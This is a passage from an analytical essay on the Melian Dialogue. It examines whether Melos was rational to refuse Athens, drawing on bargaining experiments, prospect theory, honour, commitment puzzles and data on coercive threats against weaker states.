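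| Who met | Both co-operated | One hawk, one dove | Both played hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two disadvantaged players | 89.9% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Two advantaged players | 4% | 8.9% | 51.2% |
| One of each | 0.5% | 81% | 8.2% |

Disadvantaged players co-operated with each other but hardly ever managed to co-operate with advantaged ones. In about nine out of ten meetings between unequal players, neither tried the co-operative move. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, weaker players often co-operated with stronger ones. The results differ perhaps because the players now kept their roles and the game was different. If the result applies to Melos at all, it suggests that the Melians were more likely to get fair treatment from other weak cities than from Athens. But many of those cities were already paying tribute to Athens, and some had soldiers in the army besieging Melos.

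Both experiments are distant analogies. As Morley points out, Varoufakis did not try to reproduce the situation at Melos, and treated a co-operative move in a game as the equivalent of a moral argument. The Melians' appeals to justice gave Athens nothing, whereas a player who co-operates offers the other side a real gain. Morley also warns that if people tend to moralise when they are weak, a stronger opponent can take moral arguments as a sign that it has the advantage and become even less willing to compromise.

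The experiments also explain what the Melians said better than what they did. Disadvantaged players in the Sydney experiment usually gave way to a hawk, as the envoys wanted the Melians to do. Only 8.2% of the unequal meetings ended with both sides playing hawk, the closest equivalent to the war at Melos. Those players lost two dollars and went on to the next round.

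## Did the Melians misjudge the odds or gamble to avoid a certain loss?

A Melian leader who voted to refuse may have thought the city's chances were good, or he may have known they were poor and gambled because surrender meant losing its freedom for certain. Hervey considers both explanations, along with Lebow's view that life without independence was worthless to the Melians and the suggestion that the rulers were protecting their own positions. He rejects the last two and concludes that the Melians misjudged the odds.

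### Fortune and the just

Hervey takes this explanation from the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who wrote about Thucydides in 1964, and from Clifford Orwin, whose 1994 study draws heavily on Strauss. According to Strauss, the Melians believe that power and chance decide wars. They admit that Athens has more power, but they think chance depends at least partly on the gods, who favour the just. Because Melos has attacked nobody, they think it can expect more than its share of luck. Orwin calls this view of the gods "respectable" and thinks the Melians chose sensibly, given that they held it.

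The Melians never gave a figure for their chances, but they seem to have thought them about even. In the translation Hervey uses, they trust that they "will not be inferior" in the fortune that comes from the gods, and that Sparta will make up for their lack of power. If both hopes came true, the two sides would be roughly level. An even chance is almost twice the hopeful estimate of 27%, but less than the 60% that someone who valued submission at 0.2 would need to justify refusing if defeat meant destruction. Even on the Melians' own view of the war, refusal made sense only if they valued submission at less than 0 or expected defeat to be milder than destruction.

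They also seem to have become less confident as they talked. Strauss and Orwin notice that the Melians switch to the optative, a Greek verb form often used for wishes, when they discuss Spartan help. Hervey thinks that by their final answer they were relying mainly on fortune. If so, they ended up relying on the hope they had the least evidence for.

### How people choose between losses

Ober and Tomer Perry proposed the rival explanation in 2014. They argued that Thucydides understood what psychologists now call prospect theory, which describes how people's choices under risk depart from expected utility. According to Hervey, they conceded that people who followed expected utility would have surrendered.

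Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979. For a revised version, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), they asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student found a 95% chance of losing $100 about as bad as losing $84 for certain, and so would take that gamble over a sure loss of $90, even though the gamble loses $95 on average. When the chance of a loss was at least 50%, the students took the risky option in 87% of their choices. When the chance of a gain was at least 50%, they played safe 88% of the time.

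Tversky and Kahneman explain this pattern with two functions. The first gives the value of an outcome, measured as a gain or loss *x* from a reference point, which is usually the person's present situation:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 means each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before, so losing $100 feels less than twice as bad as losing $50. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

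The second function replaces the probability *p* of a loss with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

This gives unlikely losses more weight than their probability warrants and likely losses less. A 5% chance of avoiding a loss therefore influences the choice more than it should. The formula for gains is the same, with 0.61 in place of 0.69. The numbers are medians for the 25 students, and individuals varied a good deal.

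### Losing 70 for certain, or probably losing 100

To apply the theory to Melos, we can use independence as the reference point and set the loss of everything at 100. Suppose a Melian regards submission as a loss of 70 (−0.4 on the scale used so far) and thinks resistance has an 80% chance of ending in destruction. His expected loss from resisting is 80, so to maximize expected utility he should submit and lose 70.

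Under prospect theory, submission has a badness of 70^0.88, or about 42.0. Destruction has a badness of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, but its 80% probability gets a weight of only 0.669, so resisting has a badness of 0.669 × 57.5, or about 38.5. Resistance now looks better than submission. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Most of the change comes from the decision weight. If this Melian used the true 80% probability but kept the curved value function, resisting would come to 46.0 and he would still submit.

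Prospect theory doesn't favour every desperate gamble. If the chance of defeat is 95%, its weight is 0.85, resisting comes to 48.9, and submission is better again. The two options are about equal when the chance of defeat is 86%. So this Melian would refuse if he saw about a 14% chance of success, whereas under expected utility he would need 30%. The table gives the same comparison for other values of submission, with defeat always meaning destruction.

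| Value of submission (*x*) | Loss, out of 100 | Chance needed, expected utility | Chance needed, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 80% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 60% | 51% |
| −0.4 | 70 | 30% | 14% |
| −0.6 | 80 | 20% | 7% |

Prospect theory changes almost nothing for the farmer who valued submission at 0.6. It matters most for people who already hated subjection, because it lowers the odds they needed in order to refuse into the range the evidence allows, about 6% to 27%. So Ober and Perry's explanation works best for Melians who thought subjection was closer to destruction than to freedom. Those who minded it less would also have had to overestimate their odds.

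The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study chose between sums of money they did not stand to lose, so the figures are only a rough guide to a decision about a city's survival. The formula is also least reliable for very small chances, which people may greatly exaggerate or ignore. And the students were told the exact odds, which nobody could have told the Melians. Ellsberg found in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of balls in two colors than on one whose proportions they don't know. If the Melians felt the same way, the uncertainty of a siege would have made submission more attractive.

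### Hervey's case for misjudged odds

Hervey's main argument is that prospect theory describes people who know the odds but weight them wrongly, while the Melians seem to have misjudged the odds. A student who treats an 80% chance as if it were 67% still believes that it is 80%. At Melos the two sides disagreed about the chances, and the Melians justified their refusal by their hopes of good fortune and Spartan help. Prospect theory would make a distinctive prediction only if the Melians had accepted the Athenian view of the odds, and Hervey sees nothing in the dialogue to suggest that they would still have refused in that case. Since expected utility theory can already explain why people with high hopes would fight, he sees no need for a more complicated theory.

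His point that the Melians would have suffered losses even in victory also matters here, because the worked case assumes that success leaves them exactly where they started, and its result is rather sensitive to that assumption. If they lose 10 out of 100 by winning, resisting comes to a loss of 41.0, barely better than 42.0 for submission. If they lose 20, resisting comes to 43.1 and they should submit.

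Kahneman and Tversky found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. This certainty effect makes a sure gain more attractive, but it makes a sure loss look worse and drives people towards the gamble. Hervey also objects that the effect would have drawn the Melians towards surrender, since that was the certain option, but he seems to be mistaken because they were choosing between losses. Dal Borgo is referring to the aversion to a sure loss when she says that the Melians suffered from the certainty effect.

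The Melians' stated reasons are also weaker evidence than Hervey suggests. People who felt unable to accept a sure loss might well look for respectable reasons to expect success, and leaders facing an enemy had good reason to sound confident. Hervey replies that they were not bluffing, because they moderated their claims about Sparta and then went to war. But going to war shows only that they meant to resist, since people who knew they were taking a poor gamble would also have fought.

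The two explanations may also describe stages of one process. Thucydides remarks elsewhere that people "entrust what they desire to unreflecting hope" and use reason to push aside what they don't want. If the Melians could not bear to lose their freedom, that may have raised their estimate of the odds. The Athenian envoys accused them of roughly this in their parting remark. Hervey allows that prospect theory may be part of the explanation, and reports that Ober and Perry also regard the two accounts as complementary.

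The siege may help distinguish misjudgment from a gamble to avoid a certain loss. If the Melians had overestimated their chances, their hopes should have faded as the months passed without a Spartan fleet. An unwillingness to accept a certain loss would have given them the same reason to hold out in winter as in summer. The absence of new talks therefore fits the second explanation better, though fear of harsher terms could also explain it.

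### Did the threats backfire?

Serafim combines prospect theory with an argument that Athens brought the refusal on itself. He describes a "Melian trap," in which a dominant power threatens a weaker one so heavily that the weaker side feels it has nothing to lose. Because the Athenian envoys ruled out neutrality, the Melians saw both their options as losses, and people in that position are willing to take risks. Hope, which he calls a psychological multiplier, then made a faint chance of rescue seem like a workable plan. Serafim sees the refusal as a structured, defensive reaction to being cornered, not a lapse into irrationality.

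Serafim finds the same mechanism in Britain's 2016 referendum, when a majority voted to leave the European Union despite warnings of economic damage that the Leave campaign dismissed as "Project Fear." The comparison is loose, and he acknowledges that the Leave campaign also used fears, about immigration and lost sovereignty. He also chose cases in which threats had failed, so they can't show how often threats fail. Thera, which presumably valued its freedom too, seems to have joined the Athenian alliance without a siege.

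Prospect theory also gives less support than Serafim suggests to the idea that a threat can backfire. A worse threat makes resistance less attractive under both prospect theory and expected utility. If the Melian in the worked case regarded destruction as a loss of 200 instead of 100, resisting would come to 70.8 and he would submit. He resists because submission itself looks so bad. The trap therefore depends more on what Athens demanded and how it described the demand than on how frightening the punishment was.

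The answer affects what Athens could have done differently. In the worked case, an 80% chance of losing 100 feels about as bad as a certain loss of 63. If Athens had reduced the loss from submission from 70 to 60, perhaps by lowering the tribute or guaranteeing the existing government, the same Melian would have accepted. More arguments about Spartan caution would not have moved him, because he already believed that he would probably lose. But those arguments were the right ones to make to a Melian who had misjudged the odds, and a message from Sparta refusing help might have persuaded him.

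### *Elpis*

The Athenian envoys blamed the Melians' decision on *elpis*, which translators usually render as "hope." According to Fulkerson, in *The Dangerous Qualities of Hope in Thucydides*, the word occurs about 150 times in Thucydides and can mean a wish, a calculated forecast or even the expectation of something bad. Thucydides uses the related verb in his opening sentence to say that he expected the war to be a great one. The envoys' charge therefore leaves open whether the Melians had made a bad forecast or had wished instead of forecasting.

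The Athenian envoys made two separate points about hope. One was that it ruins "those who stake their all on a single throw," in Smith's translation of Thucydides. This warning is about the stakes, so it applies even to someone whose hopes are well founded.

The envoys also warned the Melians not to copy people who, "when visible hopes fail them in extremity, turn to invisible," such as prophecies and oracles, in the translation quoted by The Engines of Our Ingenuity (2016), a radio series. Fulkerson notes that Thucydides distinguishes visible from invisible hopes nowhere else. Visible hopes have grounds that anyone can examine, like walls, grain or ships. The Melians' hope of Spartan help was partly visible, since both sides could look at Sparta's record. Their trust in divine fortune was closer to an invisible hope.

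In the debate over Mytilene, Diodotus had been less optimistic about such warnings. He argued that it is human nature to form plans out of desire and to hope that luck will make them easy. If Diodotus was right, the envoys' warnings were futile, because people tempted to take a desperate risk are the least able to see it clearly.

The Athenians soon gave an example of this themselves. Fulkerson describes how they planned the expedition to Sicily without knowing the island's size or population, and set out with the highest hopes. By the end, Nicias was urging his beaten men to keep hoping because things sometimes turn out better than they look. He also argued that the gods ought now to pity the Athenians, which is close to what the Melians had said. The Athenians' failure suggests that knowing the danger of hope gives little protection against it, though it doesn't make their advice to Melos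 wrong.

Schlosser (2013) argues in *Hope, Danger's Comforter* that Thucydides presents hope both as one of the most dangerous political delusions and as the only possible response to despair. Fulkerson similarly observes that people in Thucydides who have no hope never win. The Spartan commander Gylippus, who led the defence of Syracuse against the Athenians, told his troops that the greatest hope gives the greatest zeal, and he could point to battles they had already won.

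Hope in this sense doesn't require a mistaken forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can hope for something he considers very unlikely, such as a miraculous cure. A Melian could have correctly put the chance of rescue at 5% and still hoped for it every day. His hope might even have improved the odds slightly, because defenders who despair are more likely to open the gates.

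This is a good reason for people already under siege to keep hoping, but a much weaker reason to choose a siege. In the summer of 416 the Melians could still accept the Athenian terms, so hope was not yet all they had. Submission would also have left them some hope, since a subject city might later recover its freedom.

### Reasonable beliefs and reasonable choices

Hervey concludes that a decision based on such beliefs can't count as fully rational. But Ober, in his later book on Greek ideas of rationality, uses the word for the choice of means and accepts that the beliefs behind a choice may come from emotion or illusion. He finds that Greek writers usually treated such failings as departures from a basically rational way of choosing, not as a different kind of thinking. By this standard, if the Melians misjudged the odds, they reasoned in the ordinary way from bad information.

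Prospect theory reverses the verdict. The Melian in the worked case may have judged the siege accurately, but he chose the option that was worse by his own values. Tversky and Kahneman offer the theory as a description of how people choose, so it does not show that they choose well.

Changing the reference point makes the problem clearer. The envoys told the Melians that by submitting they would avoid "suffering the worst," which invites them to judge their options against the threatened disaster rather than the freedom they had always known. Suppose the same Melian instead uses life as a subject ally as his reference point. Independence is then a gain of 70 and destruction a loss of 30. The 20% chance of the gain is worth about 11 to him and the 80% chance of the loss about −30, so he submits. His decision has changed even though the outcomes and odds are the same, and refusal can't be both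 better and worse than submission just because the choice is described differently.

A Melian might answer that he dreaded, among other things, the act of handing over the city, and that losing it in a siege would have been easier to bear. In that case submission was worse for him than a loss of 70, and he may not have needed to distort the odds to justify refusing. But this is a claim about what he valued, so he would have to stand by it however the envoys described the choice.

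## Can honour, or a rule against yielding to threats, make refusal rational?

A Melian who dreaded the act of handing over the city had a reason to refuse even at poor odds. In Thucydides' account, the Melians call submission before trying everything, by people who are still free, "great baseness and cowardice". This could mean that they wanted to keep their honour as well as their lives. It could also begin a different defence, that a weak city does better in the long run if everyone knows it never gives in to threats.

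### Honour as an end in itself

If Lebow is right that life without independence was worthless to the Melians, no threat of death could have made them submit. James points out that the Athenian envoys threatened to end the talks at once if the Melians had come to discuss anything but safety, so the Melians' agreement to discuss it is poor evidence against Lebow.

Crane (1998), in *Thucydides and the Ancient Simplicity*, agrees with Lebow that the Melians valued freedom above life. He argues that a state can kill people by force but can't rule them for long without their co-operation, since they can nearly always escape its rule by resisting to the death. He also suggests that Athens killed the Melians because they were living proof that the weak don't always give way. That is a guess, as Thucydides gives no reason for the killings. Athens's threat failed to make the Melians submit, but it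 still took Melos, and it didn't need their co-operation to profit from the island because it could replace them with settlers.

The argument about death also applies only to the men. At Scione, the most recent precedent, Athens had enslaved the women and children. A Melian who thought slavery worse than death should have worried that refusing would lead to his family's enslavement.

Honour does answer another of Hervey's objections, that people who submit may become free again later. That objection is strong against someone who wants his city to be free, but weaker against someone who can't bear to have surrendered it. James recounts that more than fifty years after Thebes sided with Persia, Theban speakers were still excusing it by claiming that a small clique had ruled the city at the time.

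We can add this kind of dishonour to the earlier calculations. Suppose a Melian would value life as a subject ally at 0.6 if it carried no disgrace, and let *h* be the value he puts on avoiding the disgrace of submitting without a fight. Submission is then worth 0.6 − *h*. If he loses after fighting, he feels no disgrace. Refusal is the better choice when

*h* > 0.6 − *p* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *p* is again the chance of success and *d* the value of defeat. At the hopeful estimate of 27%, and with defeat meaning destruction, *h* has to be more than 1.06. That is over half the distance between independence and destruction. At the sceptical estimate of 6% it has to be more than 1.48. If defeat is milder, worth −0.2, the two figures fall to 0.48 and 0.73.

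So honour can make refusal instrumentally rational, but when refusal risks destruction, those refusing must value honour enormously. Some people do, although we can still object when they risk other people's lives for it.

The calculation also leaves out the option of a short resistance, which might satisfy honour if the disgrace lies in giving up without a fight. Suppose surrendering after a few weeks would have brought terms worth 0.4. For a Melian whose honour was then satisfied, this would have been better than immediate submission if *h* was more than 0.2, and far better than a siege to the end. Bosworth describes a similar case from 490 BC, when Carystus refused to join a Persian campaign against its neighbours, then surrendered after the Persians ravaged its land. Honour is therefore a better reason for the Melians' initial refusal than for holding out into the winter.

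### Is it shameful to yield to a far stronger power?

The Athenian envoys argued that the Melians were wrong about what honour required. In Thucydides' account, they say that the Melians face a question of survival, not an equal contest "with honour as the prize and shame as the penalty." Near the end they add that there is nothing dishonourable in submitting to the greatest city in Greece when it offers moderate terms. They also warn that the mere word "disgrace" has led many people into disasters they could see coming. Such people, they say, suffer a "disgrace more disgraceful" than bad luck would have brought them, because it comes from their own error.

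Bosworth thinks that this view of shame was entirely traditional. The poet Hesiod had called it senseless to oppose someone stronger, since the loser suffers pain as well as shame. The later historian Polybius thought that people deserved reproach for misfortunes they brought on themselves through folly, but not for those that nobody could have expected.

Bosworth believes that Thucydides took the same view. In 412 BC the Athenian general Phrynichus withdrew from Miletus when a larger enemy fleet approached, saying that he would never let fear of reproach push him into an unreasonable risk. Athens lost an ally because of his retreat, which later contributed to his dismissal, but Thucydides praised his intelligence. The parallel with Melos is imperfect because Phrynichus's fleet could fight again under Athenian command, whereas the Melians would have saved themselves by submitting to Athens.

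Bosworth also contrasts Melos with Mycalessus, a small town whose people Thracian soldiers massacred without warning. Thucydides laments their fate but reports the killings at Melos without comment. Bosworth takes this as a sign that Thucydides had little sympathy for people who could have saved themselves. This is weak evidence, since Thucydides often reports terrible events without comment. Crane reports that most modern readers think he uses this detached style deliberately to bring out the pathos of such events.

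Other Greeks admired hopeless resistance, and Athenians were more vocal about it than most. James quotes a funeral speech by Lysias, written around 390 BC, which praises the Athenians at Marathon for fighting the Persians without calculating the dangers. It adds that fighting for freedom with a few men is better than serving a king. A speaker in Plato's *Laws* denies that mere survival is the most honourable thing for human beings. Even Polybius was inconsistent, as Bosworth notes that he wrote admiringly of Gaza's desperate resistance to Alexander the Great.

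Greeks had respectable precedents both for the Melians' view that submitting was cowardly and for the envoys' view that it was not. A Melian leader could hold either view, and what the envoys said about shame gave him no new reason to change his mind.

### Athens and the Persian offer

Athens had itself once rejected much the same advice. In the winter after the Greek victory at Salamis in 480 BC, the Persian commander Mardonius offered the Athenians peace. Crane compares this exchange, as the historian Herodotus tells it, with the talks at Melos. Mardonius warned that Persia's power was inexhaustible, that one victory would only bring a larger army, that Athens could make peace with honour and that it was madness to resist. The Athenians admitted that they could not match Persia's strength, but said that they longed for freedom and would defend themselves as best they could, trusting in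 the gods. More than sixty years later, Athenian envoys used Mardonius's arguments on the Melians, who gave much the same answer that Athens had given him.

The Persians also offered better terms. Athens would have received compensation and extra land and remained free as Persia's ally. Crane points out that the Persians did all they could to let the Athenians describe surrender as friendship, while the envoys at Melos offered almost nothing that would protect the islanders' self-respect. If disgrace kept the Melians from accepting, more tactful terms might have reduced it without Athens giving up much, although the Athenians themselves had refused Persia's offer despite its tact.

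James calls the envoys' criticism of the Melians blatantly hypocritical. Although no one at Melos in 416 had made the decisions of 480, he argues that the envoys can't take credit for their grandfathers' courage and disown their example, since they say "we" when they mention defeating the Persians. He adds that they repeatedly describe the Melians as deliberating, but never themselves. They say they rule because of "an eternal compulsion of nature." Like a kidnapper who talks as though only the parents had a decision to make, they hold the Melians responsible for what happens next and treat their own invasion as a given.

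Bosworth rejects the comparison with 480. The Athenians had the strongest navy in Greece and a network of allies. If they lost, they could still have moved to Italy or come to terms with Persia. Melos had no such options. James replies that Bosworth relies on hindsight, and that Thucydides doesn't present the Melians' hopes as obviously more far-fetched than those of Athens. The Persians had more than three times as many ships as the Greeks at Salamis, by Aeschylus' figures.

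Bosworth has the better case on the odds. A fleet outnumbered three to one can still win in narrow waters, but the Melians had no real fleet and could only wait behind their walls. The Athenians' defiance also had limits. Crane recounts that they delayed their answer to Persia until Spartan envoys had arrived to hear it. When Sparta then kept delaying its army, Athenian envoys threatened to make peace with the Persians. The Athenians were less willing to fight on when they thought their allies had deserted them, and the Melians had no allies.

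Bosworth prefers to compare the Melians with the small Aegean islands in Persia's path, where he thinks resistance was hopeless and surrender sensible. But Melos had been one of those islands. Herodotus names it as one of the very few that refused Persia's demand for earth and water, the tokens of submission, and Bosworth himself mentions that it sent two small warships to fight for the Greeks. So the Melians had once defied a far greater power and kept their freedom. They owed that to the allied fleet at Salamis, which was more than half Athenian, but in 416 the Athenian fleet was blockading them.

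### Can a hypocrite give good advice?

According to the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, on whom James draws, hypocrites lose their standing to criticise because they shield themselves from blame they are ready to direct at others. This explains why readers resent the envoys, but a person can lack the standing to give advice and still be right, as when a doctor who smokes tells a patient that smoking will kill him.

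James thinks hypocrisy also makes an argument less convincing. A kidnapper who says that children should be with their parents doesn't believe it, or he would return the child. But the parents don't need his word for that, because they already believe it. They only need him to tell them whether he will release the child if they pay, and he knows that better than anyone.

The Melians were in a slightly different position because they did not already accept that safety should come first. The Athenians had once put freedom ahead of safety and still boasted about it, so the Melians had some reason to discount what the envoys now said about values. That history was no reason to doubt that the army was large or that Sparta was cautious, which the Melians could judge for themselves. They also had reason to be wary of claims that served Athens and that they couldn't check, such as the promise that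 they would keep their land.

Bosworth and James disagree less about the Melians' decision than they seem to. Bosworth blames the Melians' "perverse determination" to hold out against overwhelming force. James blames the Athenians for the attack and how they defended it, but he accepts that readers may also be angry at the Melian leaders' stubbornness. One can blame the Athenians and still think Melos should have submitted, just as the parents in his example can despise the kidnapper and still pay him.

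### Refusing as a policy

But most people would hesitate to say the parents should always pay, because a family known to pay is a better target. A policy of refusing might protect people from threats even if carrying it out would be disastrous.

Economists study a simple version of this problem in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $100, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept $1, but in many experiments players have rejected about half of the offers below $20. Hervey says this conflicts with expected utility theory. It does if players want only money, but a player who would gladly give up $10 to punish a greedy partner is choosing sensibly by her own values.

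A reputation for rejecting low offers can also earn the responder more money. If the proposer knows that she will turn down anything under $40, and he cares only about money, he will offer $40. But he has to know this before he makes the offer. If he learns it only when she rejects his $10, they both get nothing.

Schelling made the same point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the seller can see that the buyer would lose a large sum by going higher, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to choose. If he makes the bet in secret, or after the seller has bound herself to a higher price, it only hurts him.

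The ultimatum game differs from Melos in ways that make refusal less attractive to the Melians. A player who rejects $10 deprives the proposer of $90, whereas the Melians' refusal led Athens to mount a siege, which it could probably sustain, and Athens still got the island. The player also gives up only $10. Rejections become rare when the stakes are high enough. In 2011 the economist Steffen Andersen and his colleagues reported on games in Indian villages for sums worth many months' wages. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 players turned down the offer.

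### When refusing keeps the fleet at home

Suppose Athens knows for certain that Melos will refuse, and has nothing to gain from destroying it. Even an easy siege would then be wasted effort, so the fleet would stay at home. A Melian policy of refusing would keep the island free without a fight.

If Athens is unsure, the policy protects Melos less well. Let a siege cost Athens 1, let Melian submission be worth 2 to it, and suppose it still gains nothing from a destroyed Melos. Suppose also that once the fleet has sailed, Athens will carry out its threat. If *q* is the chance that Melos gives in, the expedition is worth

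2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1,

so Athens should send the fleet whenever it thinks that chance is better than one in three. Merely being stubborn would not have protected the Melians. They had to convince Athens in advance that they would very probably refuse.

Athens had some evidence that the Melians would not yield to threats. Melos had refused to submit to Nicias in 426 and ignored the demand for tribute a year later. But the Melians could have refused because they expected no serious punishment, and Thucydides mentions no oath or public declaration that they would fight whatever the cost. The Athenian envoys still argued with them in 416, which suggests that the envoys saw some chance of persuading them.

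Even a perfectly convincing declaration would probably have failed, because Athens stood to gain from making an example of Melos. If the example was worth 1.5, Athens would come out 0.5 ahead even if it knew Melos would refuse. The example would be worth that much if the fall of Melos lowered each city's chance of revolt by at least 1.5 percentage points, using the earlier invented figures for a hundred subject cities. Lebow's view that Athens invaded to display its resolve also supports this, since a city that resisted could serve that purpose as well as one that gave in.

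Announcing the policy might even have made things worse. If Melos had publicly sworn never to submit, other islands would have watched to see whether Athens dared to attack. Attacking would have been more valuable to Athens as a demonstration, and sparing Melos would have looked more like fear. Similarly, a criminal gang gains nothing from a family that won't pay, but it may kill that family's child to make others pay.

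The policy would have worked better if many cities had shared it. If every island had been determined to resist whatever happened to the others, destroying Melos would not have frightened them into submitting, and Athens would have faced one expensive siege after another. But each island would have been tempted to let the others do the fighting and to submit when its own turn came. By 416 nearly all of them were already paying tribute, so Melos was following the policy more or less alone.

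This suggests a test for which threats to refuse. If someone makes a threat only because he expects his victim to give in, a known policy of refusing removes his reason for making it. If he would attack anyway, refusing doesn't deter him. The envoys' talk of natural compulsion invited the Melians to think that refusal couldn't deter Athens. James is right that this was an evasion, since Athens could have chosen to stay away. It was also useful to Athens, for the same reason that Schelling's buyer profits from his bet. The less choice the Athenians seemed to have, the less the Melians could hope to influence them by standing firm.

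### Should a city keep to a policy that has failed?

Once the Athenian fleet had landed, the rule against yielding to threats had failed to keep Athens away. A Melian who had supported the rule could ask whether he still had any reason to follow it.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about this in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Only your intention at midnight counts, so you can keep the money without drinking the toxin. Kavka argued that a rational person who understands the offer can't form the intention, since by tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink.

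The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view in his 1980s work on nuclear deterrence. He argued that if a plan is the best one to adopt, even counting the risk of having to carry it out, carrying it out is rational too. Otherwise, rational people could never make a believable threat or promise that would be against their interests to fulfil, and they would do worse than people who could.

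We can apply this to a Melian who values submission at 0.2 and expects a lost siege to end in destruction. At the hopeful estimate of 27%, refusing is worth −0.46 to him. Suppose that a city with no policy has a 60% chance of receiving an ultimatum and submits when it comes. Its prospects are worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

If a reputation for refusing cuts the chance of an ultimatum to 30%, the policy is worth slightly more:

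0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.46) = 0.56.

If the policy cuts the chance only to 50%, it is worth 0.27 and the city should never adopt it. To break even, the policy has to cut the chance from 60% to about 33%. On Gauthier's early view, a Melian who had good reason to expect such a large effect should have refused in 416, even though submitting was by then worth 0.66 more to him.

Derek Parfit argued that even if it is rational to become someone who ignores threats, it can still be irrational to ignore one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb that would kill them both and uses it to force the other to work for him. Parfit thought it could be rational for the victim to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because the bomber would then gain nothing by threatening him. But if the victim later ignores a threat that he knows will be carried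 out, he kills himself for nothing, and Parfit considered that act irrational.

Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves a person better off than if he had never adopted the plan. Keeping a costly promise can pass this test, because the promise may already have brought something valuable in return, but carrying out a failed threat doesn't. The Melians' policy of resistance was meant to deter Athens with the threat of a siege. By this standard they should have dropped it when the envoys arrived, because it had already failed to deter Athens.

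The Melians could have answered that their policy of not yielding to threats had worked, since it had kept them free for the first fifteen years of the war. That would be a good reply if Athens had stayed away because it expected them to resist. But Athens had other uses for its ships for most of that time, and Thera had also stayed outside the alliance at first but ended up on the tribute list. Thucydides also has the Melians credit the fortune sent by the gods with preserving their city, not a reputation for firmness.

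A policy of refusing to yield to threats can still be worth following after it fails to deter one, if there will be more threats to deter. A city that survives a siege may find its neighbours more careful afterwards. But Melos was risking its existence, and a destroyed city cannot benefit from its reputation. The benefit would have gone to other places that Athens might attack next, if the trouble of taking Melos made it hesitate. Athens sent a much larger fleet to Sicily the following year, which suggests that it did not hesitate.

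## How have other weak states fared when they refused?

The destruction of Melos is a single case, so it can't show whether weak states usually lose by refusing. Political scientists have compiled data on hundreds of modern threats and wars between unequal states, in which the weaker side often refused and sometimes did well. How strongly these cases support the Melians' refusal depends on what Melos had in common with the states that succeeded.

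### Two hundred and ten threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened force if it refused. The Athenian ultimatum would fit this definition. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. Full compliance was less common when the threatening state spent more on its military than the target did (36.2%) than when it didn't (59.6%).

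A target could still fare badly when a threat failed. Sechser counts a threat as failed if the target met only some of the demands, or if it refused and was then defeated by force. Saddam Hussein, for example, rejected an American demand to leave Kuwait, and a coalition drove his army out after six weeks of fighting. The figures therefore show that weak states often refuse, but not that refusing is wise.

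Threats that came with troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5% of the time for other threats. The Melians faced the more effective kind, since an army was already on their island.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects that these data, taken at face value, would mean military weakness is an asset in coercion. Sechser's explanation is that strong states are more willing to risk a refusal.

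### Why superior strength can make a threat fail

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser starts from the trade-off that Powell described, in which a state that doesn't know how determined its target is can make a safe demand or risk a larger one. Suppose it wants territory worth 1, has a 40% chance of winning it in a war, and would lose 0.2 by fighting. A hesitant target, for whom war would cost 0.3, would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid it. A determined target, for whom war would cost only 0.1, would give up no more than 0.5. The threatening state can safely ask for 0.5, or ask for 0.7 and risk a war worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to it. The larger demand is the better choice if it thinks the chance of facing a determined target is below

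(0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 40%.

Now suppose the threatening state grows stronger, so that its chance of winning rises to 50%, its cost of war falls to 0.1 and the target's costs rise by half. The threshold rises to about 55%, so the state will make the larger demand even when it thinks the target is slightly more likely than not to refuse. Its threats fail more often, but it does better on average.

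Sechser then adds a possible second demand. A hesitant target now has a reason to refuse terms it would otherwise accept, because refusing makes it look determined and may bring a smaller demand next time. If the later dispute matters half as much as the present one, the hesitant target in the first example concedes only 0.6 instead of 0.7. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate this concern and so offer too little to offset it. His *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) tests the idea on more than 200 threats and finds that states give in more readily when they don't expect to be challenged again.

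Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro make the related argument in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. They support this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. That is rather indirect evidence about the leaders of a small state facing an invasion.

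The first part of Sechser's explanation fits Athens well, because Athens demanded full submission and would lose little if refused. The second part fits Melos less well, because in the model a target that fights and loses still exists when the next demand arrives.

### How weaker sides win wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of very unequal wars between 1800 and 1998, and that its share rose over time. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because it usually has other commitments. He included a war if the stronger side still led by at least five to one. The 30% figure slightly overstates how often the weak won, because he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong.

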